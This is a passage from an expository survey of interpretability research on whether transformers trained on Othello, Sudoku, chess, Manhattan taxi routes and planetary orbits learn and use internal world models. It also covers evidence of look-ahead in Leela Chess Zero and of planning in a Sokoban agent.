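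The encoding makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". But someone who had only tried linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model. Whether a representation looks simple can depend on which property we look for. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law, but a nonlinear representation of distance.

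In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Othello, the square was the right unit and only the labels were wrong. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a case in which the unit was wrong too. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles from lists of placements, such as "5 in row 1, column 1". It completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

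After the network had read a puzzle's clues, linear probes could tell which digit was in a given cell only 80% of the time. Probes that asked whether a given row, column or 3-by-3 box already contained a digit were perfect in the middle layers, for all 27 of these units and all nine digits. This fits what solving the puzzle requires, since a digit can go into an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. But knowing which digits each unit contains isn't always enough to locate them. For example, row 1, column 1 and the top left box can each contain a 5 in a different cell.

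To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took a position in which it was about to place a digit and changed its activations to indicate that the digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. Editing one of the middle layers lowered the placement's logit by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the network's top prediction in over 99% of cases. About 73% of the new predictions were still valid placements on the original grid, so the edit had not simply disrupted the network.

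Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes could also read off which digits remained possible for each cell, with perfect accuracy in some middle layers, so their conclusion that the network doesn't represent the grid cell by cell is too strong. The probe directions for two cells in the same row, column or box were similar, which suggests that the network works out each cell's possible digits from its row, column and box. The researchers also found 91 neurons in the last layer, covering all 81 cells, that each respond when exactly one digit remains possible for a particular cell. Removing a cell's neurons lowered the probability of the right placement there by 0.59 on average and barely affected another cell with only one possible digit.

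### When the board is there but unused

Small versions of Othello-GPT show that a network can represent a board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained versions with one to eight layers. Even the one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could identify which discs were "mine" and "yours" from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks.

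The researchers then tested whether each network used its information about the board to predict moves. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on one of them, and edited its activations to represent the board that the other move would have produced. If the network used the board, its predictions should then have resembled those it makes after the other move. This did not happen in the one-layer networks, but it did in a network with four layers and a single attention head.

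In the eight-layer network, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probes there were nearly perfect. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there. So a probe's accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to whether that layer still uses the information the probe detects.

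Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the network's predictions often included all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got the whole board right. This became more common toward the end of the game. The same trend appeared when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, and the network can probably find them with simpler cues. The board still affected the predictions, since editing it after move 30 left 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit. So Othello-GPT uses its board, but it also seems to have other ways of finding legal moves.

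### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following a list of moves would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each update, so a full game would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. It must instead work out the position from the whole list more or less at once.

Empty squares are easy to identify because discs never leave the board, so a square outside the center is empty exactly when its token has not appeared. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which moves have been played, and a probe can then tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is harder. Many attention heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, or only to the opponent's. The network's activations also contain directions that represent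 which discs changed color on the last move.

In 2024, a team of researchers tried to reverse-engineer the rest. They concluded that the network probably relies on a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are not always right. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note, traces one of them. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the network pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". This is a reasonable guess, since a move on A4 that traps the discs on B4 and C4 needs another of the opponent's discs at the far end, such as D4. But if the move trapped discs along a different line, B4 or C4 may still be "mine". When the rule is wrong, the network reaches the right answer only in later layers, once other rules have outweighed it. The team saw this pattern in many games, with the network's estimate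 for a square rising and falling from layer to layer.

Finding the legal moves also depends on local patterns. For a move on a corner, there are three directions to look in, and a trapped line can contain one to six opposing discs, so 18 patterns can make the move legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns. The team looked for neurons that respond to them and scored each neuron by its F1, which combines precision (how often the pattern is there when the neuron fires) and recall (how often the neuron fires when the pattern is there):

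F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each detected a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. The neurons in layers 4 to 6 (with the first layer as 0) whose patterns all make the same move legal covered 75.2% of all patterns at that standard. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the F1 threshold was lowered to 0.9 and all neurons were counted.

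The team also tested whether these neurons affect the predictions. Ablating single pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by just 0.03%, so the effect was small but specific. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by 15% on average. The researchers think these neurons even out the predictions, because training on random games rewards the network for giving every legal move the same probability.

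Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

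Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns. For each square, they ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes the move legal, and used a different pattern for the same square as a control. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 when the first pattern was present and 0.031 when the control was. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases with the first pattern and 1.5% with the control. So the neurons contribute to the behavior their trees describe, but the network usually still predicted the move without them. The researchers take this as a sign that other mechanisms are involved.

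The evidence for the heuristic reading is incomplete. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 fit no short tree, though this may partly reflect the method, since a tree four questions deep can't express a pattern with five conditions. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without using such heuristics. The 2024 team could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm. It's unclear whether the right collection of heuristics would itself be an algorithm, and the same question arises for arithmetic in language models. Unreliable local rules don't count against the claim that the network represents the board, because together they produce a board that is over 99% accurate and that the network uses.

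### Does it know the rules?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learns a hidden model of the rules as well as of the board. But a board representation alone doesn't show this, because a network can use the same representation under different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with variants, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. The networks represented the board similarly for each game. In the disappearing-disc variant, directions found with ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board as directions found with the variant itself.

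Some openings are legal in two of the games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a component in the middle layers that carries information about which game is being played. When they changed it, the network applied a different game's rules to such an opening. This is better evidence about rules than a board probe can give, because it concerns what the network does with the board.

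Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of ordinary Othello in the activations. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and playing where only the opponent could legally play. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and told the three kinds apart. But they did not edit the activations, so it's unknown whether the network uses these distinctions. The total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game to 7.1% at move 58. Li's error rate of 0.01% is far lower because it counts only the top prediction.

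The championship version gives more reason for doubt. Cao and colleagues report Vafa and colleagues' finding that this network may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves is replaced by other legal ones. Expert games contain few bad moves, so they give a network little chance to learn which moves are illegal and which are merely bad. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network that is probably memorizing statistics can still have near-perfect legal predictions and a near-perfectly readable board. The championship version is a weak example of this, though, since Li's best probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time.

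According to Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models on lists of chess moves and argued, from their outputs and from probes for the board, that they had learned a model of the game consistent with the real one. Balogh and Jelasity set a stricter standard, soundness, which requires a network's next move to be legal after every legal sequence of moves. Testing typical games can't establish soundness, because a single illegal move after any other legal sequence would disprove it.

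One study trained 24 networks on random chess games or on games by people and chess programs. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. Adversaries then played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings from its training data. At each turn, the strongest adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games. Errors also add up over a game without an adversary. When the same network in effect played itself, with White's illegal moves corrected, it made an illegal move as Black in 17% of games.

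The same adversary beat a network trained on 16 million human games less often, in under 40% of games. But after 60 random legal moves, which lead to positions that people rarely reach, it beat the network in 86% of games. None of the 24 networks was sound, and many became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks used their boards. One adversary chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Against the networks trained on random games, it forced illegal moves less often than random play did. When it forced the network trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14% of the time. The researchers conclude that the board has no causal role in most of the networks. However, their probes read only the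 last layer. In Othello-GPT, edits to the last two layers had no effect even though the middle layers used the board, so the chess networks may also use a board in earlier layers.

Soundness is a demanding standard for knowing the rules, since a person who knows the rules of chess can still make an illegal move when tired or unable to see the board. But the chess networks failed most in unfamiliar positions and in games longer than those they trained on. Someone who knows the rules can apply them there as well as anywhere else, so these failures are evidence against the networks knowing them.

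This result may not hold for Othello-GPT, whose game is simpler. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards suggests that it can find legal moves in positions outside the games it trained on, though each of those boards came from changing a single square. But it makes errors late in the game and relies on rules for particular squares that sometimes fail, which suggests that this ability is imperfect. The evidence supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, uses that representation, and has learned to find legal moves in positions like those that random play produces. It does not yet show that the model knows the rules well enough to find the legal moves in any position.

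## Disputed world models behind taxi routes and planetary orbits

Othello-GPT's errors in unusual positions were evidence against the claim that it knows the rules of the game, but such errors can mislead. A driver with a perfect map still takes wrong turns if she loses track of where she is, and her route alone may not show whether the map or her sense of position was wrong. Researchers have disagreed about this for transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks' answers first suggested that they had learned the street map, but harder tests suggested that they had not. In September 2026, researchers looked inside one of them and found a map.

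### Learning Manhattan from turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides from 2014. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each street labeled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence consists of the origin, the destination, a list of moves such as "N NW NE E", and an end token. It doesn't list the intersections the taxi passes through along the way.

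The researchers built three training sets and trained a GPT-2-style transformer on each. The first contained the shortest route for each ride. The second contained the shortest routes after the researchers randomly lengthened some streets to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, which choose a legal street at random at every intersection.

The networks looked competent by the usual standards. On new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. Nearly all the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

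A system can predict legal moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions may also allow the same next moves, with the legal moves differing only many moves later.

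### The tests that the taxi networks failed

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. In their compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Whatever is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network that tracks the taxi's position should accept the same continuations after both. They sampled 30 continuations x from the network after route A and checked, for every move in each of them, whether

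P(xₖ | route B, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) > 0.01

A pair failed if even one move fell below the threshold. The random-walk network passed for 50% of positions, the shortest-path network for 10%, and the network trained on routes with traffic for 5%. Othello-GPT scored 98% on a version of the test for Othello boards, so a network can pass this kind of test.

They also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and traced them on the real intersections. Whenever a route made an impossible move, their program added a street that made as much as possible of the remaining route valid. The resulting map contained streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could only be flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they randomly relabeled moves in valid routes at the network's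 own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

This control rules out isolated mistakes in writing down a move, but not errors in tracking the taxi's position. After a tracking error, a network may output several moves that suit a different intersection, which would probably distort the drawn map more than single wrong labels do.

In the detour test, the researchers overrode some of the network's moves with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of the moves at random reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network did much better, but it still completed only 51% of its routes when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move it had rated least likely. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New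 York City".

### A map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over many rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction u(v). By comparing new activations at layer 18 with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

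They then tested whether the network uses these directions, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the destination lies one move east of intersection X and one move north of intersection T. The network receives a route that brings the taxi to X, so it should predict "E". The researchers change the activation h at layer 11 to

h′ = h + 1.5 · u(T) − 1.5 · u(X)

If the network relies on its encoded position, it should now predict "N", although its input is the same. In 200 such scenes, the edit made the network predict the move that leads from T to the destination 93.0% of the time. Edits using the directions of random intersections did so 8.0% of the time, and without an edit the network never predicted that move. The researchers had used the same 200 scenes to choose the strength of the edit, so 93.0% may be slightly too high. When they compared several networks on a larger set of scenes,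 the edit worked 82% to 87% of the time in the three trained on random walks.

The network also encodes how the intersections are connected. Beckmann and colleagues applied its final output step to the average activation for each intersection and recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of them. A linear probe predicted which intersection a given move would lead to with 89.2% accuracy, even for starting points it had not been trained on.

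To reach its destination, a taxi needs a direction as well as a street map. The network represents that direction in what the researchers call a goal compass, a plane in its activations in which the angle encodes the direction of the destination. Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal. But for destinations at least 18 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%, while removing a random plane had no effect. So the network can follow the streets without heading toward the destination, and a test that counts only legal moves would miss this failure.

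### Why a network with a good map leaves the streets

The drawn map is based on 6,400 routes that Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. On routes of this kind, the network reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal move 8.5% of the time. Their explanation combines three properties of the network.

The directions for the 4,516 intersections overlap, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variation, so this is a case of superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbor's. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so a signal of strength 500 for the true intersection also gives its neighbor a strength of about 335. Random noise would have to close the gap of 165 for the wrong intersection to score higher. If the true signal drops to 244, which is typical of one kind of failure, the gap is only about 80.

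The signal for the current position also weakens when the destination is far away. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, weakened the signal in about 87% of cases. The researchers don't know what purpose this serves, if any. Noise grows with the number of moves taken. A ride's origin and destination were typically 9 moves apart in the training data and 32 apart in the stress test. The network imitates the wandering routes it learned from, so after 60 moves it may still be 20 or more moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of those in training-like rides and 5.4% of those in the stress test, where they account for 57% of the illegal moves.

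Many confusions are harmless because the network tends to confuse an intersection with one that has the same legal moves. It groups intersections by their legal moves, and for 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for their own group than to the average for any other. The network can then correct itself, because it works out its position partly from the positions it encoded over the previous moves. It makes illegal moves when the signal weakens further and it confuses intersections with different legal moves.

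The researchers sorted the illegal moves by what the activations looked like just before:

| State of the network before an illegal move | Stress test | Detour test |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with an overlapping direction is more active than the true one | 25% | 33% |
| The true intersection is the most active, but others promote illegal moves | 24% | 9% |
| An intersection with an almost unrelated direction is more active than the true one | 29% | 49% |
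| A signal to end the ride is active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 9% |

Overlap between directions best explains the first two rows. In the third row, the largest in both tests, the position signal has nearly collapsed, and the competing intersection's direction barely overlaps with the true one. In their summary, Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between overlapping features. That claim is somewhat stronger than their breakdown supports, because a weak, noisy position signal fits more of the cases.

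Causal evidence supports that part of the account. When the network had encoded the right position, the researchers weakened the signal and added noise, and the network began to make illegal moves. In the stress test, removing the noise from the position code cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

Detours cause trouble in the same way. The least likely legal move usually leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly produces the long, distant rides in which the signal is weak. A single forced move disturbs the position code no more than one of the network's own moves.

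The network failed the compression test for a reason the test's design had not allowed for. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair the activations after both routes indicated the right intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score dropped from 98% to 17%. The network did treat the two routes differently, as the test indicates, even though it had placed the taxi at the same intersection after both.

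### What a correct position repairs

If the network's map is sound and its errors come from losing track of the taxi's position, supplying the correct position should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the network's activations. In the stress test, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 52% to 69%.

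The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the stress test but only about a quarter in the detour test, where more than one ride in four still failed. Some of these failures may not involve the streets at all, since 10.7% of detour rides without the repair made only legal moves but ended at the wrong place. The repair is good evidence that the network can use its map, but it has little practical use because it relies on a position that the researchers calculated from the real street map.

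Another network located itself more reliably without help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, proposed training a transformer to predict its own next final-layer activations as well as the next token, to encourage it to keep a compact summary of its situation. Beckmann and colleagues tested a small taxi network trained this way on random walks. It encoded the wrong intersection most strongly in 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network, and succeeded with 78.5% of detours. The two networks were similar on most internal measures of the map. The small network had gone through its training data six times and the large one once, so the difference may come from longer training.

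The networks trained on shortest routes are a different matter:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted by a probe | Exact legal moves recovered | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 63.1% |

For these two networks, the internal evidence supports the 2024 conclusion. Both have a working internal representation of the direction to the destination, which may be much of what they need for an ordinary trip. The figures depend somewhat on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a linear probe identified the current intersection with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. But editing the position along the probe's directions produced the intended move only about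 20% of the time. The network therefore contains most of the information about position but makes limited use of it.

The network that found the best routes therefore had one of the worst maps. A network trained on shortest paths rarely sees wrong turns or roundabout routes, so it learns little about the streets off the usual routes. Random walks are poor directions, but they cover the whole map, so they teach a network more about its layout. The versions of Othello-GPT trained on championship games and on random games differ in the same way.

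### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The planetary case begins with equally good predictions, but so far nobody has found a working mechanism that would explain the failures away. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

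Accurate predictions of orbits are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned Newton's law, since someone can make them without it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a new task, to predict the force on a planet. After learning from 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

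The researchers also fine-tuned the network on force strengths from a much larger set of solar systems, then ran symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

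The control had an advantage, because a light planet's path hardly depends on the planet's own mass and the network therefore could not have inferred that mass from the orbit. The researchers had anticipated this and included two points with known forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied along each orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reflect both masses. The formula was still wrong, with F proportional to m₁/eʳ.

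The force experiment is an example of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network on 100 labeled lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 such labeled datasets. For each dataset D, they compared the labels m_D(x) and m_D(x′) that the network fine-tuned on D gave to two new lists, x and x′. If the network generalizes according to the board, it should score well on both

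R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | same board )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | different boards )

A network that gives every list the same label gets a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with random functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and the network again generalized poorly.

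An inductive-bias probe is a transfer test that measures how a network behaves after learning something new, without reading its activations. Its advantage over ordinary probes is that it doesn't matter whether the network stores discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Its disadvantage is that a network may represent the board and still not rely on it when learning from 100 arbitrary labels. The results also depend on the new task. When the task was to tell which player had more discs on the board, the transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, and the one trained from scratch reached 75.4%.

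A smaller experiment with language models shows that a model can fail a transfer test without lacking the relevant knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without mentioning that they were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor, and the formulas fitted to those guesses were wrong. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, but they failed to recognize that it applied here, which is a different limitation from not knowing the law.

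Vafa and colleagues suggest that their Othello networks sort boards by which moves are legal and neglect other differences. Fine-tuned networks gave more similar labels to two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, alongside distinct internal directions for nearly every intersection. A network can therefore group states by legal moves and still have a detailed map, so behavior that reflects the grouping does not show that the details are missing.

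*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the orbit network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighboring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues searched the token vectors for directions that match the true coordinates and found only rough ones, with an R² of 0.86. Plotted along these directions, a circular orbit looks like a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a network without accurate positions cannot compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

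This supports the negative verdict but doesn't prove it. The token vectors are only the network's input, and its later layers may work out finer positions, as its accurate predictions suggest. Liu and colleagues also trained new networks on continuous coordinates. They report that networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while networks given only the most recent positions came to represent Newtonian forces. If this holds up, the original failure was due to how the researchers presented the data and set up the network, and transformers can learn the law.

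### When a mechanism restores a claim

Beckmann and colleagues showed that a network can take illegal taxi routes when it has a good street map but loses track of its position, so the routes don't prove that the taxi network failed to learn the map. The researchers found the map inside the network, and when they changed the encoded position, the network's moves changed accordingly. This evidence goes further than the defense of language models that miscount the letters in "strawberry", which doesn't show that they can count.

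This restores the claim that the network represents the streets and uses them to choose its moves. It doesn't show that the network can navigate Manhattan reliably, because the network still fails about as often as it did in 2024. A passenger should care about reliability, but someone who wants to improve the network should also care that it represents the streets, since this suggests training on longer and more distant rides before trying to teach it the streets again.

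Part of the disagreement is about what "recovering a world model" means. Vafa and colleagues defined it by outputs alone. Under their definition, a network recovers the world model if it gives a non-negligible probability to exactly the routes that are possible in the real city. The random-walk network fails by that definition, whatever is inside it. Their broader conclusion, that the network lacked anything like the true street map, went beyond the definition, and the later evidence contradicts it for this network.

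Measurements supported the claim that the random-walk network has the right map but misreads it. They found a map in that network but little of one in the two trained on shortest routes, and the weak position signal predicted when illegal moves would occur. Without such a comparison, calling a failure a lapse in performance would be little more than a guess, because the same excuse could be made for any system, as Chomsky's critics complained.

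## Looking ahead in chess, Sokoban and simulated control

The taxi network's goal compass gave it the direction of its destination but not a route. A driver can often reach a destination by always taking the street that points closest to it, without considering any street beyond the next one. The claim that a system plans is stronger, because it means the system works out what would happen several steps later and chooses its present action accordingly.

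People tend to see planning when a system gives something up now for a later gain. In one chess position, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and a white rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A person who finds the knight move has usually seen the checkmate. A network trained on a huge number of positions could also find the move by reflex, because a knight on g6 tends to win in similar positions.

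To show that a network looks ahead, researchers need evidence that it represents a later move or its result, and that this representation affects its current choice. Planning requires more. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Search here means comparing several possible lines of action, so a system can look ahead along a single line without searching.

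### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure that tries out moves and replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone. It processes a position once and computes a logit for every legal move, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Unlike Othello-GPT, it receives the current board as its input. It was trained to reproduce, in a single pass, the results of searches that an earlier model had run. This might teach a network to look ahead, or it might only teach it to choose strong moves without considering what follows.

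Leela may well play many positions without looking ahead, so the researchers looked for positions that seemed to require it. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as a move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because the researchers would not know which line to look for inside the network. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, many of which involved sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The results below are weaker for puzzles without this pattern.

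For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, because such a change should have little effect on a shallow reflex. Then they patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time.

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, as expected, because the network computes a move's logit from the squares where it starts and ends. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) became important. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other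 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in Leela, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the connection between those two squares was the strongest of the head's 4,096. When the researchers set that connection to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, removing the one connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela probably has other ways to pass this information along.

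Other heads seem to help work out what follows from the third move. The researchers identified 78 of the network's 360 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the researchers used puzzles with longer lines and blocked the information that flows from the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that moves there. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This result is the hardest to explain as a reflex, because a network that only recognized patterns in the current position would have little use for what a piece could do from a square it has not reached.

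Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It scores every square y by comparing its activations h(y) with the activations h(t) at the square where the first move lands:

P(third move lands on y) = softmax over y of [ (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t)) ]

U and V are learned matrices, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers modeled the probe on the attention head in layer 12, so the probe's formula has the same form as the one for computing attention weights. Applied after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

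Together, these results support the claim that Leela looks ahead to its own next move in many hard tactical positions that it solves. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. They also say they lack a precise account of how the look-ahead works. And because they picked the positions where look-ahead seemed most likely, we can't infer from their results how often Leela relies on it in an ordinary game.

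### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays Sokoban very well. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by rewards, without a built-in component that predicts how the puzzle will change. DRC agents solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before their first move. This looks like planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that learned heuristics might produce the same behavior.

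They therefore looked inside one of these agents. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per square in each layer. For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, though an arrow was sometimes missing.

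To find out whether the agent follows these paths, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction that leads onto the long route at the square where it begins. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time, perhaps because almost any disturbance can steer the agent away from the short route. Edits to the path of a box succeeded 56%, 73% and 81% of the time in the three layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random directions. The researchers made the 200 puzzles of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

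Extra time improves the plan itself. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the paths in its activations increasingly matched its later moves. Among copies of the agent saved during the first part of training, those whose future moves the probes could read more accurately also solved more extra puzzles when given time to think.

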